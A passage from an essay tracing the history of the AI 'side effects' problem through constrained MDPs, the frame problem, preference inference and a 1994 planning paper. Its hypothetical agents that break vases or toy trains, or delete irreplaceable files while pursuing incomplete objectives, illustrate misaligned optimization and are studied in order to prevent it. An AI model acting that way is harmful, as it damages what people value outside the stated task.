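The four explanations are compatible, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. One could test them by searching robotics papers from before 2016 for discussions of damage that the objective had left out. If simple environments were the main cause, researchers whose robots worked in homes and on roads should have raised the problem well before those who worked on games. If engineers were fixing the damage themselves, the papers might contain little about it, but the code and laboratory notes behind them should contain penalties that people added after something went wrong. Knox and colleagues learned a good deal by writing to authors, and someone could do the same for older papers. For planning, one could check whether domains with many symbols unrelated to the task led researchers to notice side effects sooner.

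The view that the objective was the designer's job is harder to test as an explanation. If it was the main cause, people who studied objectives should have been the first to study side effects. Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post fits that pattern, but research on learning rewards from demonstrations, under way since at least 2000, had concentrated on weights. This explanation still seems the strongest of the four, because it also accounts for why benchmarks had only one score and why designers treated adding a penalty term as routine engineering.

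## The case that constrained optimization already covered it

Amodei and colleagues wrote that a designer usually wants a task performed "subject to common-sense constraints". Apart from the word "common-sense", this describes a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), in which an agent maximizes one quantity while keeping others within limits. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, with telecommunications as a main application. A network operator, for example, might want to carry as much traffic as possible while keeping the average delay below a limit. One can argue that the delay plays the same part as the vase in the 2016 paper, and that the paper restated a problem operations researchers had known for at least 17 years.

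A constrained MDP has the states, actions, transition function and reward function of an ordinary one, plus m cost functions. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximize E_π[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

subject to E_π[ Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to m

Here t numbers the time steps, γ is the discount factor, and E_π is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π. The first line is the agent's expected total reward. In the second, cᵢ(s, a) is the cost of type i of taking action a in state s, and dᵢ is the largest expected total of that cost the designer will accept.

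A common way to solve the problem is to turn the limits into prices, using a function called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E_π[ Σ γᵗ R ] − Σᵢ λᵢ ( E_π[ Σ γᵗ cᵢ ] − dᵢ ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The multiplier λᵢ is the penalty for each unit of cost i. An algorithm finds the best policy under the current multipliers, raises the multiplier for any cost over its limit, lowers the multiplier for any cost under its limit (though never below zero), and repeats.

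In the earlier example, the direct route through the vase was worth about 0.904 and the detour about 0.886. If breaking the vase has a cost of 1 and happens at the fifth step, the direct route has a discounted cost of 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. If the limit d is zero, only the detour is allowed, so the constraint reverses the agent's choice. In the Lagrangian, the direct route is worth 0.904 − 0.951λ, which drops below the detour's value once λ passes about 0.019.

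The limit applies to an average, so with d = 0.1 the best policy still takes the direct route at random about one time in ten (0.1 / 0.951 ≈ 0.105) and breaks the vase each time. A designer who wants the vase never to be broken has to set the limit to zero, which works like the hard constraints that planning researchers proposed in 1994.

The Lagrangian makes a constraint behave like a penalty, so it also covers the 2016 paper's other wording, "to the extent possible". It also improves on adjusting collision penalties by hand, as engineers had done, which was in effect a search for λ by trial and error. None of the twelve works that Amodei and colleagues cited for side effects is about constrained MDPs. It is fair to criticize the paper for this omission, since its own wording comes so close to the definition of a constrained MDP.

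### The unlisted laptop

Suppose that a robot on the detour catches a charging cable and pulls a laptop off a desk. A third route avoids both objects but takes 14 steps, so its value is about 0.869. Nobody wrote a cost function for the laptop, so the detour still has a cost of zero, and the robot takes it because its value is higher, at 0.886. The constraint led to this accident, since an unconstrained robot would have broken the vase and left the laptop alone.

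A second cost function would protect only the laptop. Constrained MDP theory covers how to find the best policy once the cost functions and their limits are given. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) mention constrained MDPs among earlier approaches and object that "exhaustively specifying constraints is difficult", just as specifying reward functions is. They wanted designers to be able to state what an agent should do without also listing everything it should not do.

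A defender of the older theory can correctly reply that a cost function need not name any object. A single function could penalize the agent for anything that moves or breaks, which would cover the vase, the laptop and any other object, and a constrained MDP could use it. But someone still has to decide which changes count and what to compare them with, and those decisions are the hard part of designing an impact penalty, a cost for changing the environment in general. An algorithm that solved every constrained MDP perfectly would still send the robot past the laptop if the cost function did not cover it. Constrained optimization is therefore a tool for avoiding side effects rather than the same problem, because a full solution to it would not also solve the side effects problem.

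### Starting from a safe region or policy

The control methods that Amodei and colleagues did cite start from something already known to be safe, so they may not seem to need a list of harms.

Reachability analysis begins with a set of forbidden states and works backward to find every state from which the system might be unable to avoid them. For example, a quadcopter that must not hit the ground and can slow its descent by at most 5 meters per second every second needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop from a downward speed of 10 meters per second. At that speed, it can fly freely above 10 meters, and a cautious policy takes over and brakes when it reaches that height. The calculation is reliable if the model of the quadcopter is accurate, but the designer has to specify which states are forbidden. If the designer forbids only hitting the ground, the quadcopter can blow papers off a desk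 with the draft from its rotors and still be in its safe region.

In their discussion of safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues made a similar point about robot helicopters that switch to a fixed avoidance maneuver when they get too close to the ground. They thought this approach worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them in advance. The same point applies equally to side effects.

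In robust policy methods, the designer specifies a set 𝒫 of plausible transition functions, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P)

A policy π's guaranteed reward is the lowest value of V(π, P), its expected reward under transition function P, across all plausible P. An algorithm can improve a known policy safely by accepting only changes that increase this guaranteed reward. Suppose the known policy is a route that touches nothing, and the reward depends only on how soon the box arrives. If the route through the vase is faster under every plausible transition function, the algorithm will switch to it, so starting from a policy that avoids side effects doesn't ensure that the improved policy will avoid them.

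One could extend the same idea to uncertainty about the reward itself. Turner and colleagues describe robust optimization as picking the course of action with the highest worst-case return across a feasible set of reward functions. This would protect the laptop if some function in the set penalized breaking it heavily enough. They did not adopt the method because they did not assume a designer could specify the set.

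García and Fernández's 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning shows how much research already existed. It divides the field into methods that change what the agent maximizes and methods that change how it explores. The first group includes constrained MDPs, along with methods that optimize the worst case or penalize variation in the agent's returns. The second group guides exploration with outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or with a measure of risk. A researcher looking for ways to enforce a safety limit in 2016 would have found many in the survey. But methods that guard against low or variable returns would not stop an agent from breaking a vase if breaking it left the return unchanged.

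Reversibility comes closer to what the 2016 paper called for. Some researchers on safe exploration, including Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel in 2012, kept the agent where it could always undo its actions. This rule protects the vase and the laptop without anyone having to list them, provided the agent's model includes them. It was meant to stop an exploring agent from getting stuck, as a Mars rover might in a crater, but it would also prevent many side effects.

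Turner and colleagues found a theoretical advantage in requiring an agent to keep the initial state reachable, which limits how much value it can destroy under the designer's true preferences. They also observed that agents often cannot follow this rule, because many environments change irreversibly whatever the agent does. The rule also fits common sense imperfectly. A cleaning robot has to use up detergent irreversibly, and although it can close a door it left open, it may not be able to bring back the cat that got out.

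### Why an optimizer disturbs what nobody listed

The strongest evidence that people had already seen the problem in terms of optimization is a remark by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be very undesirable if people care about one of those variables. He published this on the website Edge in November 2014, among the responses to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk that dismissed much of the alarm about AI as mythology.

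This remark describes a large part of the side effects problem 19 months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It also counts against the idea that constrained optimization had already solved the problem, because the danger comes from variables that nobody constrained. In the passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, Russell uses the remark to support a warning about highly capable machines whose goals do not quite match human values. He does not ask there how a designer could protect the other n − k variables without listing them.

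Whether an unlisted variable goes to an extreme depends on how it is linked to the objective. Suppose a robot's objective depends on how clean a floor is and how long the job takes, but not on how much water it uses or the color of the walls. If more water always cleans slightly better, the robot will use as much as it can get. It has no reason to repaint the walls, because their color makes no difference to the floor.

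The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions the remark on other grounds. It accepts that extreme values are likely when maximizing the listed variables pushes them beyond what would occur naturally, but says this is less obvious when they only have to reach plausible values. For example, a robot that only has to make the floor clean enough could stop after one bucket.

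Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the argument into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value bᵢ. The attributes can't all be high at once because resources are limited, a constraint written C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute. The robot gets a proxy utility that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and it keeps raising that utility until it can raise it no further.

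Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

The main theorem is that optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level u, however low, provided that at least one missing attribute has a low enough minimum. This holds for every such proxy exactly when, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, compactness here means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

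Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. The person cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, which cannot fall below zero and whose squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 and diversity and well-being start at 6, for a utility of 16, and that the system maximizes a proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement. Raising these two may help at first, and utility can reach its maximum of 20 when all four values are 5. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero, which leaves the person with a utility of about 14.1, lower than at the start.

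The theorem still applies after another attribute is added to the proxy, as long as one remains missing. It generalizes what happened with the laptop, but its assumptions fit an office robot only loosely. The proxy in the theorem keeps rising with every listed attribute, whereas a robot that has delivered its box has nothing more to gain. Most objects in the office also don't compete with the delivery for resources. The theorem is a good argument that omitting attributes is dangerous when an agent optimizes very hard for something open-ended, but a weaker one for simple tasks.

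One of the model's two remedies is for the robot to hold every attribute missing from the proxy at its initial value. If it can, a suitable proxy matches the person's true utility at every state the robot can reach, so increasing either one increases the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a robot do this for a large and unknown set of attributes, and that difficulty is the side effects problem again.

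The other remedy is for the person to watch the results and change the proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the only safe instruction is to switch the robot off at once, because the robot might destroy a great deal for a negligible gain. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can instead list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the utility gained from each extra unit of resources. In the example, sensitivity is 0.25 for an attribute at 2 and about 0.083 for one at 6, so listing the two low attributes helps until all four reach 5. But the person has to notice every attribute that matters and act before much damage is done.

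Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare incomplete objectives to incomplete contracts, which economists had studied for decades. Contracts leave things out because people make mistakes, because some terms are hard to enforce, and because thinking through and drafting every case is expensive. Designers leave things out of objectives for similar reasons. This is a better analogy for side effects than network delay because it starts from an incomplete list of terms.

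### Learning the constraints

If nobody can write out all the constraints, an agent might infer them from what people do. Suppose two routes across an office take equally long, and a person who is able to use either takes the left one ten times in a row. If only time mattered, the chance of this would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If the right-hand route were off limits, it would happen every time. The demonstrations therefore favor a constraint by about a thousand to one.

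The constraint itself is harder to identify. The person may be avoiding a vase, a wet patch on the floor or a colleague who likes quiet, and ten trips to the left are equally consistent with all three. Moving the vase and watching again could help, but only if the agent can consider the vase as an explanation. Apprenticeship learning had the same limitation.

Turner and colleagues describe a method by Shah and others that uses the initial state of the environment as evidence, without needing demonstrations. If a room that people walk through every day contains an intact vase, they have probably taken care not to knock it over, so the agent should avoid it too. The same reasoning would protect the laptop on a busy desk. It is less informative about a fragile object in a corner that nobody visits, because the object would have survived whether or not anyone cared about it.

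### Asking about side effects

Another reply is that the agent can ask the user what it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a way to do this without asking about everything. The method divides the features of the environment into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those whose status it doesn't know. The agent treats the unknown features as forbidden to change until the user says otherwise, whereas an ordinary constrained MDP allows anything the designer hasn't ruled out.

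To find the best safe policy, the agent solves a linear program whose variables are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. These numbers have to be consistent with the transition probabilities, and they have to be zero in every state where a forbidden or unknown feature differs from its initial value. So the method is itself constrained optimization, with a limit of zero on visits to those states.

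In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Two others require opening a door and moving one of two boxes, and a slower one requires only opening the door. Suppose the carpet route takes 5 steps, the box routes take 7 and 8, the door route takes 10, and a route that changes nothing takes 16. The robot may ask one question, about two features.

The robot first works out which features could matter. If it were allowed to change everything, it would cross the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then plans again with the carpet forbidden and finds the route past the first box, which makes that box and the door relevant. Forbidding combinations of these features shows that the second box is relevant too. A third box and another door never appear in any best route, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the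 example, a rule for skipping redundant combinations removed 11 of the 16 that the robot would otherwise have checked.

Next, for each question it could ask, the robot finds the situation in which that question has the highest regret, meaning the number of steps that the best alternative question would have saved.

| Features in the question | What the user would allow in the worst case | Best route with the right question | Route left to the robot | Regret |
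|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Door and first box | 7 steps | 10 steps | 3 |
| Carpet and first box | Door and first box | 7 steps | 16 steps | 9 |
| Door and first box | Carpet | 5 steps | 16 steps | 11 |

Every question that includes the second box has a maximum regret of at least 9. The robot therefore asks about the carpet and the door, because that question has the smallest maximum regret. It then takes the fastest route the answer permits. Since it never changes anything without permission, a badly chosen question may waste time but cannot make the robot unsafe.

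Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. In every case where they compared it with an exhaustive search, it found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret, and for longer questions it was much faster. A simpler method that added features greedily did about as well for short questions. The gap between the two methods was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. When it could ask about nearly all the unknown features, the choice of method hardly mattered.

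In these trials the robot always had at least one safe route before asking any questions, because the left column and top row of the grid never contained carpets. Real rooms may not have one. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with a robot that starts without a known safe route and tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

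The method would protect the laptop if the robot's model included it, even if the user had never mentioned it. That is a large improvement on the constrained MDP, because the designer only has to list what is in the room, not what people value. A good vision system might produce much of that list. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the complete model of its environment, and a robot cannot ask about an object or a consequence that its model leaves out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) treats constraining the agent's actions as one of several existing approaches, and focuses on agents that don't know about their side effects.

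Much of the mathematics predates 2016. In Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), an agent that is unsure of its reward function asks a user about it and uses minimax regret to judge when it has asked enough. Policies chosen by minimax regret came much closer to the best possible result than policies chosen only for their worst-case reward. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge borrowing ideas about regret from this work, but they took their example from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and list formulating the side effects problem for this type of model among their contributions. The earlier researchers were trying to learn a reward function efficiently, and they could have asked a user how bad it would be to break a vase only if the reward function already included the vase.

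## The case that it was a version of the frame problem

Listing everything a robot should leave alone resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. When they tried to describe actions in logic, they found that they had to state what each action left unchanged, as well as what it changed. Amodei and colleagues mention the frame problem only in their footnote, as an obstacle to efficient specification that "intuitively" seemed related to side effects. If the two problems are the same, researchers had been working on side effects for 47 years by 2016, and much of that work had succeeded.

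### Stating what stays the same

McCarthy and Hayes wanted to prove that a person could talk to a friend by looking up the friend's number and dialing it. The proof failed because their premises didn't imply that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number. They could add that as a premise, but a longer sequence of actions would need many more like it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example. One rule is that painting an object a certain color gives it that color, and another is that moving an object to a place puts it there. Someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its color. Frame axioms are the missing statements that moving an object doesn't change its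 color and painting it doesn't change its position.

A program with 50 actions and 1,000 facts has 50,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes 5 facts, 250 of these pairs are changes, and the other 49,750 each need a frame axiom. Anyone who adds one more fact has to go through all 50 actions again.

Most actions leave most facts unchanged, so an obvious shortcut is to assume that a fact stays the same unless there is evidence that an action changed it. AI researchers call this rule the common sense law of inertia. It is hard to express in classical logic, where adding premises never removes a conclusion. If a program using such logic concludes that moving an object left its color unchanged, it cannot withdraw that conclusion when it learns that someone moved the object into a pot of paint.

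### Persistence and minimal change

The planner that Fikes and Nilsson presented in *STRIPS* (1971) handled inertia outside the logic, by having the program carry over every fact that an action's lists of changes left out. *STRIPS, a retrospective* calls this the "STRIPS assumption" and counts it as part of what was arguably the project's key technical contribution. In the example above, 250 entries on the lists replace nearly 50,000 axioms.

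McCarthy kept the rule inside logic with a method called circumscription. People and intelligent programs, as McCarthy explains in *Circumscription*, often have to jump to the conclusion that the objects they can show to have some property are the only ones that have it. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied the method to the frame problem by minimizing what he called abnormality. A simplified version of the rule is

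holds(f, s) and not abnormal(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))

where f is a fact, s a situation, a an action, and result(a, s) the situation that follows the action. Circumscription considers only the interpretations with a minimal set of abnormal cases, meaning that no other interpretation gets by with just some of them. Moving an object has to change its position, so that case is abnormal. Nothing forces its color to change, so the color persists. If someone later adds an axiom about pots of paint, another case becomes abnormal and the program drops its conclusion about the color.

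Minimizing change proved harder than it sounds. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. The sensible prediction is that the gun stays loaded during the wait and the victim dies. In another interpretation, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives. Each interpretation has one abnormal case after the loading, either the death or the unloading, so simple circumscription does not rule out the second. Researchers eventually found methods that handle such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", citing a 1997 book among other work.

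Two related problems concern other gaps in the description of an action. The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to succeed. For example, a car may not start if there is a potato in its tailpipe. The ramification problem is the difficulty of specifying an action's indirect effects. For example, when a robot picks up a cup with a spoon in it, the spoon moves too.

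### The resemblance

"Moving the box does not change the vase" is a frame axiom. Changing "does not" to "should not" turns it into one of the prohibitions that the designer in the 2016 paper could never finish listing. A robot with 50 tasks, in a room that takes 1,000 facts to describe, would need close to 50,000 such prohibitions. In both cases, a short default can replace the list. A STRIPS planner assumes that an action changes only what is in its lists. Similarly, a designer could make an agent prefer that anything its goal leaves out stay the same.

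Klassen and McIlraith develop this comparison furthest in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*. They place underspecified objectives in a series of challenges that includes the frame and qualification problems. For many of these, researchers had to find a systematic way to fill in what a person had left unsaid that also agreed with common sense. The solutions often minimized something, which for the frame problem was change. Klassen and McIlraith regard avoiding side effects as one part of an "objective interpretation problem", which sometimes calls for minimization too.

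Turner and colleagues call side effect avoidance "a version of the 'frame problem'", because an action can have many effects and penalizing all the bad ones is impractical. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, instead treat the frame problem as an analogy, which they borrow from formal verification. Someone proving that a program is correct has to specify the many quantities it leaves unchanged. They argue that a reward function usually specifies the task but may omit the equivalent "frame properties", the things the agent should not do.

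Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the division as two parts of a reward function, which one can add together:

R(s) = R_task(s) + R_env(s)

In the vase example, R_task rewards the agent for delivering the box, and R_env covers how it should treat everything else, whatever the task. Lindner and colleagues connect only R_env with the frame problem. R_task is relatively easy to get right because a designer thinks about the task from the start, but R_env has to cover anything else that might happen. Lindner and colleagues regard a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of R_env.

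Both defaults also have the weakness that "no change" depends on how one describes the world. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by calling a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge was on, so that switching the fridge on or off changed a fact about every particle in the universe. Amodei and colleagues give the more practical example of a spinning fan, which may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designer represents the state. The weakness is more serious for side effects, because a logical description can cover all the fridgeons with one rule, but an agent penalized for every changed fact would treat switching on the fridge as a catastrophe.

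These comparisons are good evidence that researchers found the frame problem useful for thinking about side effects. But all of them come from researchers who already had the 2016 paper, so they don't show that anyone working on the frame problem had studied side effects.

### Predicting the damage correctly

If the problem of side effects is the same as the frame problem, a full solution to the frame problem should also solve side effects, after a change of vocabulary. The STRIPS planner in the earlier box example already had such a solution. Once its domain included the vase, it correctly predicted that the vase would break, but it still pushed the box.

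The same holds for reinforcement learning. A transition function describes the entire next state, including the vase, so it already specifies what each action leaves unchanged. An agent that plans with a perfect transition function correctly predicts what will happen to the vase but still has no reason to protect it. Conversely, a program that only answers questions about what would happen in a factory faces the frame problem, but it can't break anything because it doesn't act on the factory.

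The history of planning research also suggests that the problems were separate. In 1994, researchers who wanted their planners to avoid harm had to propose extra constraints, even though the planners could already predict what an action would leave unchanged. The ordinary planner in the 2022 experiments by Klassen and others was also built to assume that things stay the same unless an action changes them, and it still caused side effects.

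Assuming that facts persist by default can even hide damage. Suppose the domain includes the intact vase, but the designer forgets to specify that pushing the box breaks it. The planner then predicts that the vase will stay intact. Even a planner that preferred to change as little as possible would push the box, because it would predict no damage. An agent therefore needs accurate predictions, including predictions of indirect effects, before it can avoid side effects. A better account of ramifications would correct the prediction, but an ordinary planner would still have no reason to avoid the damage.

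Philosophers have a broader version of the frame problem, which seems closer to what the 2016 paper called common sense. Fodor and Daniel Dennett asked how a robot could know which of its many beliefs to reconsider after acting, without going through all of them. The robot would need a sense of what is relevant, but in these discussions relevance depends on the robot's job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot taking a cup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it should notice that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it should notice the surface the cup was standing on. For a robot told only to move a box, the vase is irrelevant unless it gets in the way. One could broaden relevance to include whatever matters to the people in the room, but then a solution would have to include their preferences, which are the missing part of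 the objective.

### No change as a prediction and as a preference

The claim that moving an object doesn't change its color is about the world, and anyone can check it by looking at the object afterwards. Checks like this helped research on the frame problem. When simple circumscription allowed the conclusion that a gun had unloaded itself, researchers could tell that the method was at fault because they knew how guns behave.

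The claim that people would rather a robot left an object alone is a guess about what they want, and examining the object cannot confirm it. A half-full coffee cup on a desk looks the same whether its owner is coming back for it or hoping someone will clear it away. Klassen and McIlraith observe that whether a change is good or bad often depends on the people it affects. They recommend minimizing all side effects when there is no definite information, and call this a conservative stance.

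The two defaults also rest on different evidence. Inertia is a reasonable assumption because most actions change very little, whereas a preference for no change rests on the 2016 paper's assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. After a pipe bursts in an office, inertia is still as good an assumption as before, because the furniture stays where it is, but nobody wants the room to stay flooded.

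A preference for no change also influences what the agent does, whereas a prediction alone does not. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing an agent for how far the present state is from the initial one, and rejected the idea as very naive. Such an agent would resist every source of change, including natural processes and people's actions. Shah and colleagues later demonstrated this in a small simulated room with a toy train running on a track. An agent with this penalty immediately broke the train to keep it in place.

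Klassen and McIlraith acknowledge that this naivety "does not stand out so much" in classical planning, which ordinarily assumes that only the planner's own actions change anything. With no trains or colleagues in the domain, the room stays unchanged as long as the planner doesn't change it.

### Inferring preferences from the initial state

Shah and colleagues replaced the general guess with an inference about what a particular person wants. Their method treats an intact vase in a busy room as evidence that the people there avoid breaking it.

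The method imagines a person, Alice, who has been acting for T steps before the robot arrives. As in apprenticeship learning, her reward for a state s is a weighted sum of features, θ · f(s), and the robot has to infer the weights θ. It assumes that Alice acts almost at random when her options are about equally good and nearly always picks the best when one is much better. It sees only the last state, s₀, so it has to consider every history that could have led there:

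p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over all histories τ that end in s₀

The algorithm looks for the weights that make s₀ most likely, taking into account a prior that favors weights near zero. The robot then acts on a combination of Alice's inferred reward and the reward its designer specified, and a parameter sets the balance between them.

Suppose Alice can cross a room by three equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, she would pick a route at random, and the vase would survive one crossing with probability 2/3 and 20 crossings with probability (2/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3,300. If she took care to avoid the vase, it would certainly survive. An intact vase is therefore weak evidence that she cares about it after one crossing but strong evidence after 20, even though the robot saw none of them.

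Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid environments where the specified reward usually left out something Alice wanted. The table compares the method with an agent that followed only the specified reward and with one that was also penalized for any change in the features. In these tests, the robot knew where Alice had started.

| Environment | Specified reward alone | With a penalty for change | With inferred preferences |
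|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no reward specified | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needing a battery, included in the reward | Succeeds | Succeeds only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Train needing a battery, left out of the reward | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

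The battery environments are the clearest example of how a preference for no change fails. The train stops unless someone gives it a new battery, and using a battery is irreversible, so the penalty counts it as damage. But one of the two original batteries is gone and the train is still running, so the inference is that Alice considers the train worth a battery.

The penalty does better in the last environment, which resembles the fragile object in a corner that nobody visits. Alice's route never took her near the vase, and the robot walked straight through it when it knew where she had started. When the robot was uncertain where she had started, it avoided the vase, because it also considered histories in which she could have broken it.

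Some preferences leave no such trace. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so the method would not infer that they care about it. Shah and colleagues think this limitation matters little for household robots but could become important for more capable systems.

The robot must also assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a period, it remains unsure what she wanted. If it assumes too long a period, it can still infer what to avoid, because an intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she avoided breaking it. But it may underestimate her interest in apples, because two apples in 100 steps suggest that she hardly wanted any.

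The method also relies on two inputs that relate directly to the frame problem. The first is knowledge of how the environment changes, without which the robot cannot distinguish features of the room that people produced from those that would have been there anyway. Research on the frame problem was trying to provide predictions of this kind. The second is a set of features chosen by hand, including the number of broken vases, so the method has the same limitation as apprenticeship learning.

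*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed both requirements by learning the features along with a model that simulates human actions backwards in time. In simulated physical environments, the algorithm reproduced a specific skill after seeing a single state from an expert's performance. That is a considerable technical advance, although copying a skill is a different test from leaving a room undamaged.

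### What kind of precedent the frame problem was

One can accept that the frame problem concerns prediction and still argue that it was a precedent, because it supplied a usable default of changing nothing unnecessarily. In the earlier example, this default would have protected both the vase and the laptop without a list of things to protect. In Shah and colleagues' tests, it protected the vase that Alice never went near, where the more sophisticated inference failed.

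This is a good reply, but it doesn't establish that the default in the 2016 paper came from research on the frame problem. Amodei and colleagues introduce a penalty for changing the environment as something that "seems natural", and they could easily have thought of it on their own. The influence of that research is clearer in planning, where Klassen and McIlraith explicitly had it in mind and went on to build planners that minimize change.

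The frame problem is therefore best classed as an analogous problem that also supplied tools: a default of no change and methods for predicting what an action leaves unchanged. It isn't a restatement of the side effects problem in the way that Goodhart's law is a restatement of part of reward hacking. The two problems differ most clearly in the exceptions to their defaults. A STRIPS designer writes down once that pushing a box moves it, and this remains true whoever owns the box. When an agent instead prefers no change, the exceptions, such as a battery worth using or a cup worth clearing away, depend on the people in the room, and solutions to the frame problem offered no way to find them.

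## A 1994 planning paper that stated the problem

*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) is the best evidence that the problem of side effects was not new in 2016. Research on the frame problem was about prediction, but Weld and Etzioni, two planning researchers at the University of Washington, asked how to stop an obedient machine from doing damage. They took their title from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They wanted a version of this law that an ordinary planner could follow.

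Weld and Etzioni begin with two scenarios. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed, but leaves the steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. Both agents complete their tasks but harm something not mentioned in the order, like the robot that breaks a vase while moving a box. Weld and Etzioni conclude that some ways of carrying out an order are better than others, and that sometimes an agent should not carry it out at all.

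Weld and Etzioni also wanted a general solution, for much the same reason as Amodei and colleagues. A designer could make a simple reactive agent harmless by building it carefully, but would have to repeat the work for every goal the agent might pursue and every user with a different idea of harm.

### Two kinds of constraint

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function that ranked states of the world, but a planner might then have to compare every possible plan to find the best. Proving in temporal logic that each action was harmless would also take too much computation. Instead, they let the planner accept any plan that achieves the goal and obeys two kinds of constraint, which they called dont-disturb and restore.

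The constraint dont-disturb(C) tells the agent not to make the statement C false wherever it was true at the start. The software agent's constraint is

dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )

where ∨ means "or" and f can stand for anything. A file may disappear from the disk only if there is a copy on tape.

For the formal definition, let W₀ describe the world before a plan of n actions begins, and let Wⱼ describe it after action j. Let θ be any way of replacing the variables in C with particular objects, and let W ⊨ Cθ mean that the resulting statement follows from W. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

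if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The comparison with W₀ means that the agent only has to avoid new violations. If C is the condition that nobody else can read a certain user's files, and one of those files is already readable, the agent can leave that file as it is. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can never contradict one another. Constraints that require a condition to hold over a period of time can conflict, and no algorithm can detect this in every case.

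The weaker constraint, restore(C), lets the agent make a mess as long as it cleans up by the end, for example by closing drawers or recompressing files. If G is the user's goal, the plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

So C has to be true again after the last action, except where the goal itself requires it to be false.

A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over a restore constraint. If the software agent can free enough space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse. But it should leave a file uncompressed if that is the only way to carry out a command.

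Both wordings in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" arguably have precedents in this hierarchy. A dont-disturb constraint resembles performing a task "subject to common-sense constraints", and a restore constraint resembles avoiding side effects "to the extent possible". Weld and Etzioni also defined each idea exactly, which the 2016 paper did not.

### Four repairs

A planner of the type they used builds a plan by adding actions that achieve its subgoals. Weld and Etzioni made it check each effect of a new action against each dont-disturb constraint first. A function called violation returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. For example, making P false breaks "P or Q" only if Q is false, so

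violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q

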